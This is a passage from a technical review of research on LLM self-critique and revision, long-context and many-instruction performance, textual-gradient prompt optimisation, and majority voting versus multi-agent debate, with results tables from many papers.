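|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 15.8% | 84.6% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.4% | 81.2% | 33.8% |
| GLM-4 9B | 8.3% | 85.4% | 12.9% |

Llama succeeded with 76.2% of its own drafts, so it was far ahead regardless of which model wrote the draft. All four models also did better with another model's drafts than with their own, although for Qwen the difference was about three texts. Easier drafts cannot explain this, because Llama did better with Gemma's drafts than with its own, while Gemma did better with Llama's. Each model may have writing patterns that return when it revises. If so, a model that revises its own work is at a slight disadvantage even when the criticism is perfect.

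In another test, the researchers kept the draft fixed and varied how many words the program told the model to add or remove. Each model had its own pattern of errors, which reappeared on new texts. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much and add too little. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything between removing 10 words and adding 20. A version of the same model was the best reviser of research reports in the tests above, so a model that handles one type of comment well may not handle another well.

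Depending on the task, 79% to 90% of unsuccessful attempts also included a draft identical to an earlier one. Models that had repeated themselves in the first four revisions were much less likely to succeed in the next four. To test whether the conversation history kept models repeating themselves, Jiang and colleagues took cases where Llama or GLM had begun to do so and deleted everything except the current draft and its feedback. The share of cases in which the next revision was not a repeat rose by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM, but the final success rate rose by only 11 and 5 points. With other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more likely.

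### Larger critics and larger revisers

If the reviser limits the quality of the revisions, a better critic should improve them only slightly. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,000 writing tasks in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. They replaced either the critic or the reviser with a larger model from the Qwen or Llama family and kept everything else the same. The experiment isolates the reviser by holding the critique fixed, but the critiques may be wrong because nobody checked them against a known answer. The table shows the average changes on 10-point scales across five comparisons of critics and four of revisers.

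| Change | Quality of the critique | How closely the revision followed it | Improvement in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Larger reviser | unchanged | +1.29 | +0.39 |

Using a larger reviser improved the text about four times as much as using a larger critic, but the contrast is weaker than it looks. The smaller model wrote all the drafts in the reviser comparisons, so a larger reviser might have improved them without any critique, and the experiments did not test this. The critic's size also mattered more in the Llama family, where increasing it from 8 to 70 billion parameters improved the text by about 0.14 points.

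In one of the paper's examples, chosen to illustrate the mismatch, the better critique was less useful. For a story about martial arts, the smaller critic suggested a rival and a stronger role for the mentor, and an 8-billion-parameter reviser largely made those changes. The larger critic proposed a redesign in which the symbolism, rival, climax, ending and dialogue all had to fit together. Its critique scored higher, but the same reviser adopted only isolated pieces of it. Several self-generated critiques could cause the same problem when their suggestions depend on one another, even if every suggestion is good.

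Kim and colleagues also measured how much critiques improve a second attempt. With Qwen3-8B as the reviser, scores on a 100-point scale rose by 0.97 without a critique, 1.01 with a general request to improve clarity and relevance, and 1.49 with a critique from the much larger gpt-oss-120B. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to write critiques that this reviser could use, and those critiques raised scores by 2.78. When they shuffled the critiques so that each draft got one written for a different draft, the gain fell to 0.55. The benefit therefore depended on critiques that suited both the draft and the reviser.

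*3DCodeEdit* also found that the critic does not have to be the strongest model. GPT-6 Luna was a worse editor than the three best models but reviewed their edits about as well as they did themselves. But weak editors could not judge their own edits.

### What this implies for self-generated critiques

An experiment in *Seq@K* connects these results to self-critique by varying only the information available to the critic. Five models each attempted 30 tasks that required specialist knowledge from a supplied text. The measure is the share of the first attempt's failed requirements that the best later attempt met.

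| What the model received before each new attempt | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing; each attempt started afresh | 36.5% |
| Its earlier attempts and the fact that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that could not see the rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that could see the rubric | 73.8% |

A critic without the rubric is in the same position as a model reviewing its own work, and revising from its critiques repaired no more than starting again. The revisers were able to use good feedback, since the same procedure with better-informed critics doubled the repairs. On these tasks, then, the main obstacle was that the critic did not know what the answer needed. More critiques from the same critic would help only if some named requirements that the others had missed.

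Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about an answer by rereading its own work without outside information. They tested five models from 2024 and 2025 and found that self-revision left accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics almost unchanged. But people revising their own answers under the same conditions improved from 83% to 88%. Rereading can therefore help a reader who uses it to think further, so the failure is specific to these models and prompts, not inherent in self-revision.

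The experiments also don't test what happens when a reviser receives false criticism. Meeting over 90% of requests is good when every request is justified, but the more readily a reviser complies, the more harm false critiques do. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a geometry problem that a model had solved correctly with the answer 17. The reviewer wrongly objected that some of the circles the model had counted must coincide, and the model changed its answer to 7.

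The fault-counting illustration can include the damage that Mr Dre showed rewriting can do. Suppose that every revision, whatever its cause, also spoils 1.5 points' worth of good material.

| Critiques read before one revision | Net gain if they report only real faults | Net gain if they also report false faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.06 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 1.32 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1.82 | −0.44 |
| 8 | 2.04 | −1.33 |

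If all the feedback is true, a revision based on one critique is not worth making, but further critiques keep improving it, much as they did for the research agents. If the critiques also report false faults at the rate assumed earlier, three critiques still give the best revision, but it is worse than the original draft. Passing on only the faults that at least two of five critiques report would bring the gain back to 0.66 points. Revising separately after each critique would make the draft worse even if all the feedback were true, because three revisions would repair 2.82 points' worth of faults and do 4.5 points' worth of damage.

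## Experiments on long contexts and long lists of instructions

Ten critiques of the Suez draft would give the reviser a longer prompt than three would, more wrong or irrelevant text, and more changes to make at once. Any of these differences could make the revision worse. Researchers have studied them separately, mostly on tasks without critiques.

### Length without distraction

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems that models usually solve and inserted up to about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of filler between each question and the information needed to answer it. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), short programs, and adding three numbers from a list of 50.

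A model might fail at this because it can no longer find the information, so they also asked it to recite the problem word for word. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly at the longest setting, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than without filler. On the sums, it lost 59 points within 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell only 8 points.

Essays can also distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, but accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The model processed only the information and the question, as in the short version, but with a gap between them.

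| Model and task | No filler | 3,750 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 86.1% | 84.4% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 62.8% | 51.5% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programs | 57.3% | 51.8% | 7.3% |
| Mistral-7B, school mathematics | 64.5% | 62.4% | 49.4% |
| Mistral-7B, multiple choice | 53.8% | 49.1% | 42.0% |
| Mistral-7B, programs | 34.8% | 27.5% | 26.9% |

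The gap between the information and the question does not fully explain the losses. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17 when the blank spaces came first and the information was right next to the question.

Larger commercial models lost less when the filler was blank space. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and at most about 3 on the other tasks. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 to 9 points on school mathematics at every length. The figures for Claude are hard to trust, because the paper prints the same numbers for two tasks. Claude's reported accuracy on four-option questions with the most filler is also only 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may have failed to give its answers in a readable form.

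Du and colleagues improved accuracy on long inputs by having the model first copy out the relevant information, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contains only the copy and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. Part of the gain came from the copying itself, which added almost 6 points even without filler. A model revising a draft could similarly copy the comments it will use into a new prompt with the draft.

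### Irrelevant text

The content of the filler seems to matter more than its length when the prompt is fairly short. On school mathematics, adding 3,750 tokens of essays lowered Mistral's accuracy by 21 points, from 70.6% to 49.3%, while adding the same amount of masked filler lowered it by 2 points. The two tests started from different accuracies, so the comparison is rough.

Removing irrelevant text should therefore help. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models use information in the middle of a long prompt less reliably than information at either end, and some later experiments shortened prompts by cutting out the middle. But Arjmandi (2026) points out in *Distractor-Aware Truncation* that such a cut often removes the answer too. In one of his tests, BABILong, short facts about people moving between rooms are hidden in the text of old books. Cutting the middle until a quarter of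 the prompt remained left all the facts intact in only 0.8% of cases. Accuracy fell for every model, but this is weak evidence about the effect of length because almost every prompt had lost some of the facts.

Arjmandi then shortened the same prompts by removing only the book text and keeping every fact.

| Model | Full prompt | Half the length | A quarter of the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 20.0% | 27.9% |
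| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 35.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 90.4% | 95.0% |

The two weaker models improved by 8 and 10 points, mostly after the last cut, while the two stronger ones hardly changed. Arjmandi says this is because the stronger models were already at their ceiling, which fits GPT-5.5 better than Opus 4.7, which still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. On one set of questions, Opus scored 90% when the prompts contained no book text and 40% when they were 32,000 tokens long. When those long prompts were cut to a quarter of their length, it scored 35%. Each group had only 20 questions, but even a quarter of the book text may have been enough to cause most of the drop.

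Removing text can also hurt performance. When Sonnet 4.6 had to reproduce an earlier reply from a long conversation, it did 11 points worse after Arjmandi removed the turns that seemed irrelevant. He suggests that those turns supplied useful context. A filter that shortens a set of critiques could likewise remove a remark that the model needs to understand another one.

A false critique probably distracts a reviser more than these fillers do, so the measured losses from irrelevant text are a poor guide to the harm from false critiques. A passage from a novel has no obvious bearing on where Mary left the milk, and it contains no request. Critique A's objection to the last sentence of the Suez draft is about the draft, sounds reasonable and includes a request for a change.

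### Following many instructions at once

If a reviser follows each of n instructions independently with probability p, it follows all of them with probability p^n, which falls quickly as n grows.

| Chance of following each instruction | All of 5 | All of 10 | All of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between 1 and 12 constraints and checked each constraint with a program. She compared how often the models met individual constraints with how often they met all of them. With eight constraints, one model met about 41% of them individually and met all eight 5.7% of the time. If the constraints were independent, it would have met all eight only 0.08% of the time (0.41^8), or about one-seventieth as often.

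Differences in difficulty could explain this. If the model has an 80% chance of meeting each constraint on a third of the prompts and about a 21% chance on the rest, the average is still 41%, but it meets all eight constraints in 5.6% of cases, nearly all of them on the easier prompts. When p varies from one draft to another, as it surely does in revision, using the average p in the formula underestimates the chance of meeting every constraint.

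In Vasileva's test, even the strongest model met every constraint less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three constraints or fewer.

Other studies also found a decline, though it started at very different points. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), ten models were given up to ten instructions for writing a text or six for writing a program. Performance fell steadily as instructions were added, and their number alone predicted it with an error of about 10%. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) used between 10 and 160 rules and also varied their format and their place in the prompt. According to Kutomanov's review of this research, *Instruction Capacity* (2026), almost every answer from all five models broke at least one rule when there were 80 or more, whatever the format. The formula would predict this even for a model that follows each rule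 95% of the time, because it would follow all 80 in only 1.7% of its answers.

In IFScale, a 2025 benchmark that Kutomanov also reviews, models write a business report that must include up to 500 specified words. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro included almost all the required words until the list reached a certain length, then declined quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily from the start, and GPT-4o declined fastest at first. With 500 required words, the best of the 20 models included 68% of them.

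For a reviser, the number of instructions it follows usually matters more than whether it follows every one. The best model on IFScale included about 340 of the 500 words it was asked to include, which is more than it could have included if asked for only 300. Similarly, a reviser that follows 80% of ten correct comments makes eight repairs, three more than if it followed all of five. A falling success rate is a reason to remove comments only if the total number of repairs also falls or the missed comments were the important ones.

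How many instructions a model can follow depends heavily on the kind of instruction. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, rules for replacing one word with another in meaningless text, and counted 642,430 possible replacements. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, or 18 to 19 if every word in the text needed replacing. These rules are short and cannot conflict. A critique that asks for a stronger argument in fewer words is much harder to follow, so we can't infer a safe number of critiques from the number of simple rules a model can handle.

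Most of the errors in IFScale were omissions, but an added instruction can also make a model worse at other tasks. Kutomanov's review describes a 2026 experiment in which Mittal combined requirements about the form of an answer with other tasks. For one model, such a requirement lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 93% to 27%, which is closer to a regression in a revised draft than to an ignored comment. In the same experiment, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. In an older test, with requirements scattered through a long conversation, repeating them all at the end raised compliance by 22.3 points. A sequential system that shows the reviser every earlier draft and critique might therefore benefit from a single list, at the end of the prompt, of the points that still apply.

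The way researchers check compliance also affects these results. Kutomanov reports that in *When Instructions Multiply*, a judge model counted 65.7% of answers as meeting all ten instructions, while a program counted 21.3%. If a judge model overestimates compliance as much when it checks a revision against a list of comments, it will miss many of the comments that the reviser ignored. GPT-5's result on AdvancedIF, another benchmark in the review, is also less certain for this reason, since it was according to a judge model that GPT-5 met all of up to 20 criteria in 77.9% of conversations.

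These experiments mostly measure a single attempt. *RefineBench* showed that strong models do far better when they are told which items they missed and can revise.

### Pooling written feedback to improve a prompt

Prompt optimisation, the task AgentGrad was built for, is closer to revising with many critiques. A model reads answers to training questions, then comments on how the prompt should change, and another call rewrites the prompt.

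Researchers call these comments "textual gradients", after the gradients used to train neural networks. An ordinary gradient is a list of numbers showing how a small change to each network parameter would affect the network's error. Training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. Each example gives a slightly different gradient, and averaging over more examples cancels some of the random variation. Comments can't be averaged this way, so a model has to resolve any conflicts between them, such as a request for more detail and a request for less.

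Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding more training examples keeps helping in *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum*. GPT-4o-mini solved algebra problems, and GPT-4o wrote the feedback and revised the prompt. When GPT-4o read all the training examples together before each revision, accuracy improved up to 50 examples and then fell as they added more. At about 110 examples, the prompt reached the model's length limit. When GPT-4o read ten examples at a time, the system could use all 350, and its accuracy was more than one percentage point higher than the best result from reading the examples together.

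However, the small batches also gave the system many more prompts to choose from. It went through the training examples twice in every test, so pooling them all allowed only two revisions of the prompt, while batches of ten allowed 70. The number of revisions cannot explain why the pooled version got worse beyond 50 examples, because that version always made two.

Ding and colleagues attribute that decline to the length of the prompt. Each example contained a problem, a reference solution and the model's own reasoning, together about 900 tokens, so 50 examples came to roughly 45,000. They also print selected examples of the feedback. With batches of five, it was sometimes too general to use, and with batches of ten it was more specific. With batches of 100, it was long and sometimes inconsistent between rounds. In two early rounds it recommended including every step of the calculation, but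 in a later round it criticized the prompt for encouraging too much detail.

Also, the 50 pooled items were worked solutions, not critiques. GPT-4o read them, condensed what it found into feedback on the prompt, and then used that feedback for the revision. The overload therefore occurred when the critic read the solutions, whereas a reviser with 50 critiques would have to reconcile 50 separate opinions.

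Larger pools have worked in other experiments. *C-MOP* (Yan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) raised the number of examples per revision from 4 to 128 with Qwen3-30B. Accuracy on a fact-checking task rose by more than 8%, and the benefit then levelled off. That task uses short political statements, so 128 of them may take up less space than 50 algebra solutions. Yan and colleagues still worried about contradictory feedback, and their method groups similar comments, much as AgentGrad groups comments by cause.

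*CROP* (Shah, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) has the experiment closest to combining a pool of critiques. For each example, the system comments on the answer's accuracy and, if the answer is long, on how to shorten it. The reviser then reads the comments on all 128 examples at once and rewrites the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded by adding an instruction to avoid filler and full sentences. When it saw one example at a time, it tended to focus on brevity and remove instructions that the task needed. The weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash did badly even with 128 examples, because it reacted to odd details of individual cases and eventually told the model to give no explanation at all. The paper supports this comparison with only a handful of prompts and no accuracy figures, so it shows only that a strong reviser can sometimes turn a very large pool of critiques into a sensible instruction.

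### Criticism of the gradient analogy

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether written feedback behaves like a gradient. If it did, training on wrong answers should make a prompt much worse. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet incorrect answers to its training questions on science, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operations, and performance did not drop significantly on any of the three. Repeating the same 30 training questions ten times also did not make the prompt fit them more closely, although such repetition usually makes a neural network fit its training data more closely.

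Their explanation is that the feedback mostly produces general advice, such as reasoning step by step or not giving up early, and seldom contains a lesson from a particular question. One of their best prompts came from a mistake. In a puzzle about who was lying, the right answer for one character was "unknown", but the critic wrongly labeled that character as truthful. The resulting prompt included the false claim that such puzzles always have definite answers. This claim helped because the model usually answered "unknown" when it should have kept working.

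If that explanation is right, pooling more examples helps little because the advice hardly depends on them, and the peak at 50 doesn't necessarily reflect a balance between random variation and overload. This research would also have limited relevance to ordinary revision, because general advice can improve a prompt, but a comment that a draft gives the wrong year for the canal's opening has to be correct about that year.

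The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, so wrong answers may do some harm. It had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect in the main comparisons, but only a 12% chance in the comparisons that also tested each new prompt before accepting it. Leaving the answers out did worsen results in the main runs on the logic puzzles.

### Longer critiques and better revisions

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, found that longer critiques led to better revisions for one kind of critic, which suggests that length is not always harmful. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to write a web page, criticise its code without running it and then revise it. The critic first learned to judge which requirements the page met. Later training also rewarded it when its critiques led to better pages, as measured by automatic tests in a browser.

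With this two-stage training, the revised pages scored an average of 38.5 for the shortest critiques and 54.0 for the longest. For critics trained on other objectives, such as judging requirements alone, the relationship between critique length and score was weaker, or scores rose and fell as critiques got longer.

Meng and colleagues call the result descriptive because they didn't control critique length or assign it at random. The scores measure the quality of the finished pages, not how much they improved. A good first draft that received a long critique would therefore raise the average for long critiques even if the revision changed nothing. The type of page could also matter, because the critic comments on each stated requirement and so tends to write more about pages with more requirements.

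Another of their results suggests that such differences explain most of the gap. A version of the system trained to revise without critiques scored 40.0 on the same benchmark, and the full system scored 41.5. If critiques add only about 1.5 points overall, their length is unlikely to account for a 15.5-point difference. On a second benchmark the critiques added 12 points, but Meng and colleagues report the relationship with length only for the first.

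A fairer test would compare short and long critiques of the same page. The training method already produces three critiques of each draft and three revisions from each critique, so it could supply much of the data. The longer critiques would also need to vary in how much useful information they contain, since a critique can be longer because it explains one fault in more detail or because it reports additional faults.

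### Applying the results to five or ten critiques

Ten critiques of 200 words each come to about 2,700 tokens, which is less than the shortest filler in the masking experiment and about a seventeenth of the pool size at which accuracy peaked for Ding and colleagues. That length alone is unlikely to matter much for a strong current model. It can hurt small models, since Llama-3.1-8B lost 11 points on multiple-choice questions with only 3,750 masked tokens. Length could also become a problem for any model if the prompt includes a long report or many earlier drafts.

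The number of requests is a more realistic concern. In the fault-counting illustration, each critique contains 2.1 points on average, so five critiques contain 10.5 and ten contain 21. Many of these points are repeats, and merging them leaves about six different points from five critiques and about eight from ten. Merging is worth doing even if it removes no false faults, because it keeps the list near the range that many models can handle.

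Beyond that range, the effect of adding critiques depends on how the reviser fails. If it overlooks comments at random, it misses true and false ones in equal proportion, so both the repairs and the damage shrink. This can make ten critiques less useful than five, but it cannot by itself turn an improvement into a loss. Interference between requests is more dangerous, because a reviser that tries to follow them all may spoil parts of the draft that no critique mentioned, even if every comment is correct. The research agents showed no sign of such interference when they received several true requests at once.

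These results make "feedback dilution" a plausible but incomplete explanation for the decline in *LLM Review* when more than three writers criticised each other's stories. The writers were all Llama-3.2-3B, which is smaller than any of the models that lost accuracy with masked filler. The same number of short critiques would probably not overload GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. If their revisions also got worse, false or conflicting comments would be a more likely cause.

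## Comparisons with voting and debate

A system that writes eight critiques and then revises makes many more model calls than one that answers once. Extra calls can raise accuracy without any criticism, because they give the model more attempts at the question. To show that the criticism helped, an experiment has to compare the system with another method that uses the same amount of computation.

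The standard alternative is a majority vote:

1. The model answers the question several times, with some randomness and without seeing its other answers.
2. A program reads the final answer from each text.
3. The most common answer wins.

In multi-agent debate, the answers influence each other:

1. Several copies of a model, called agents, answer the question separately.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasoning, then writes a new answer.
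3. The agents repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The system takes a majority vote over their last answers.

A debate includes a vote, which may account for all of its advantage over a single answer. Debate also resembles revision with many critiques, except that each agent reads several rival answers before rewriting, rather than several comments on its own draft.

### Equal-compute comparisons

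Self-Refine with three rounds takes seven calls: a draft, three critiques and three revisions. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested whether using those calls for separate attempts would work better. Mirzaei counted every token each method generated, including the critiques, and collected 16 independent answers to each question to measure the accuracy of voting with any number of answers up to 16. Each test had 150 mathematics questions.

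| Qwen2.5 model and test | One answer | Self-Refine | Vote at the same token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

Self-Refine generated about five or six times as many tokens as a single answer, but its accuracy was identical in five of the six tests. Voting was more accurate in all six, and in three of them the difference was too large to attribute to chance. Debate, which Mirzaei ran only on the two smaller models, trailed voting by 2.3 to 5.6 points, though those gaps could be due to chance. The token counts also favored critique and debate, because they excluded the text that a model has to read.

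Mirzaei also tested using a model to choose among finished answers. When given eight answers to each MATH-500 question, the 3B model chose a correct one 52.0% of the time, while taking the most common of the same eight answers was correct 69.3% of the time. Voting also did better with the 1.5B model, but with the 7B model it led by only one or two points, which could be chance.

Bilal and colleagues' system uses eight solutions and four rounds. If every critique and correction is a separate call, it makes 72 calls, compared with eight for the vote it beat.

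Debate has a further cost when reading and writing share a fixed number of tokens. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, express the room left for reasoning as:

room to reason = window − question − (n − 1) × message length − overhead

where n is the number of agents. With a window of 2,000 tokens, a 200-token question and 300-token messages, each of five debaters has 600 tokens left, ignoring the overhead. Each of five voters has 1,800. Debate can win only if reading the other answers raises the accuracy a model could reach with unlimited room by enough to make up for this loss.

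Nguyen and colleagues compared voting and debate in 980 settings, using five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of the settings. It was significantly better in 57%, while debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The average gap was 42 points with a window of 1,200 tokens, where debaters could hardly finish an answer, but less than one point with 6,000 tokens. Lack of room is therefore a poor explanation for how debate performs with today's much larger windows. But when they gave agents the same room to reason with and without a peer's answer, they still found no reliable gain from reading it.

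### The martingale theorem

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why debate might add nothing to the vote. In its model, each agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the only wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. (Formally, the counts define a Dirichlet distribution. The agent draws a set of probabilities from it, then uses them to draw an answer.) After each round, the agent adds 1 to the matching count for each answer it read, including its own.

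Let a be the agent's count for the right answer and S its total count. If it reads N answers and k of them are right, then:

new belief in the right answer = (a + k) / (S + N)

If the agents all start with the same belief, a/S, then on average N × a/S of their answers are right. Substituting this for k gives a/S again, so the expected belief does not change. Such a process is a martingale. Another example is a gambler's money in a series of fair bets, which goes up and down but has an expected value after the next bet equal to what the gambler has now.

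The same thing happens in an urn with three red balls and two blue ones. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The ball is red with probability 60%, which makes the urn 4/6 red, and blue with probability 40%, which makes it 3/6 red. The average share of red is still 60%. An early run of either colour can leave the urn mostly that colour for good.

The theorem describes the average agent, and the final vote can get worse even while that average stays the same. Suppose five agents each start with counts of 3 and 2. A vote before debate is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the vote is right only 66.7% of the time, because the agents have all read the same five answers and their errors are now correlated.

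The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This is true when identical agents all read each other, or when an agent reads only its own previous answer, which Choi and colleagues compare to self-refinement. It can fail when agents in a ring or line read only their neighbours, because their beliefs drift apart.

A more important assumption is that every answer counts the same whatever the argument behind it, so a careful proof and a lucky guess each add one ball to the urn. The theorem therefore shows what happens if agents respond only to how many others gave each answer. The model contains no criticism, so the theorem cannot show that criticism is useless. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds criticism to the model by letting each agent also form a private critique of what it has read. If training makes these critiques favour the truth, the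 expected belief in the right answer rises. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites a different 2025 theorem, which treats debate as inference about a hidden concept and gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote.

### How much of the gain comes from voting

Choi and colleagues tested five agents on seven question sets covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common-sense reasoning, and judgements of which reply is more helpful or harmless. The table shows average accuracy.

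| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Central agent merges the answers, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting accounts for the whole gain over one agent, and debating before the vote reduced that gain. For Qwen, however, the reduction comes from a single test, arithmetic, where voting got 99% of the questions right and two rounds of debate got 76%. On the other six tests, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. For Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded.

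Choi and colleagues support the theorem by plotting the agents' average accuracy over five rounds. For Qwen, it was almost flat on most tests but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. A steady fall fits the repair-regression equation better than a martingale. The figures also start at round one, apparently after the agents have read each other's answers once. Qwen's agents averaged 54.0% on arithmetic in that round, while one agent working alone scored 81.4%, so most of the loss in accuracy may have come from the first exchange.

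Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how a program extracts the final answers. With the extraction method from an earlier debate paper, debate beat voting on school mathematics, 75.3% to 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told every agent to end with its answer in a fixed format, voting won, 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the early enthusiasm for debate may therefore reflect the same formatting problem as some apparent gains from self-correction.

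In smaller tests with GPT-4, voting and debate scored within two points of each other. With Qwen2.5-32B, the best debates roughly matched voting. Debate did better in a medical test where each agent had a different role, such as doctor or psychologist (84.2%, against 82.4% for a vote among the same agents).

Choi and colleagues also changed the debate rules to make agents more likely to keep right answers. When agents could not change a right answer once they had found it, average accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9%, but this rule requires the answer key. A practical substitute let agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised the accuracy of two-round debate to about 76%, still slightly below that of a plain vote.

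### More rounds before the vote

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, varied the length of the discussion. Three Llama 3 8B agents discussed StrategyQA questions, which require several steps of reasoning, for one to ten rounds before voting. Accuracy declined slightly as rounds were added, then rose suddenly at the tenth. Each setting was run only three times, so neither the decline nor the rise is very certain. Adding agents while keeping the discussion at three rounds raised accuracy slightly, as larger votes usually do.

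They then added a round in which agents could challenge the finished answer and propose another. Agents challenged 75% of the wrong answers the researchers had planted. But when agents challenged their own group's answers, the resulting changes brought no benefit, and on the reasoning tests about 3% of them made the answer worse. Apparently, a model can be good at rejecting another model's errors but still unable to improve its own group's answer.

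Reducing the agents' influence on each other helped. Having every agent write its own first answer, instead of improving on the first speaker's, raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points when agents also saw only each other's solutions from the previous round, with no discussion. Telling agents to be more critical added just 1.1 points.

Kaesberg and colleagues measured the 7.4-point gain against a debate with more communication and did not test an independent vote. Their improved version is close to what Choi and colleagues call ordinary debate.

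### Diverse answers and stated confidence

If debate only spreads the answers it starts with, it helps to include a correct one. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each question and started the debate with the five that differed most. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of debates with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91%. They prove that starting with more diverse answers cannot lower the chance of success, assuming that debates with more distinct starting answers are at least as likely to succeed.

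Their other change breaks the martingale by having each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10 and giving confident answers more influence. In the urn, suppose a red draw adds two balls because right answers come with more confidence, while a blue draw still adds one. The expected share of red then rises from 60% to 62.9% after one draw. If wrong answers come with more confidence, so that blue adds two balls and red adds one, the expected share of red falls to 57.1%. Models are often confidently wrong, so Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train theirs to state their confidence more accurately and to take other agents' confidence into account.

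The table shows results on MMLU, the broadest test, and on two tests that were not part of the training, GPQA (graduate-level science) and ARC (school science). "Trained" means trained to improve answers during the debate, without a reward for accurate confidence.

| Method | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, GPQA | Qwen, ARC | Llama, MMLU | Llama, GPQA | Llama, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 71.1% | 29.0% | 83.2% |
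| Ordinary debate | 72.7% | 33.9% | 88.2% | 68.0% | 31.6% | 80.2% |
| Diverse start | 74.3% | 33.4% | 88.4% | 68.7% | 32.1% | 87.7% |
| Diverse start, trained | 75.2% | 35.3% | 88.9% | 70.0% | 35.0% | 83.2% |
| Diverse start, trained with confidence | 76.9% | 36.1% | 89.0% | 71.3% | 35.2% | 85.4% |

The full method beat voting in every column. But on the two unseen tests, training without confidence provided most of the gain in three of four cases, and the models used for voting had no such training. Diverse starting answers alone beat ordinary debate in most columns but lost to voting on MMLU with both models. Across 26,624 questions, the diversity of the starting answers was very weakly correlated with the gain from debate (0.07 and 0.02).

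*When Debate Helps* (2026) found that the theorem's prediction held for Qwen2.5-3B, which gained little from debate over voting, but failed for Qwen3-4B, which kept a gain through successive rounds. Debate helped more when the starting answers more often included a right answer that the vote had missed. A newer model may be better at recognising a good argument, an ability the urn cannot represent.

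### Which questions debate helps

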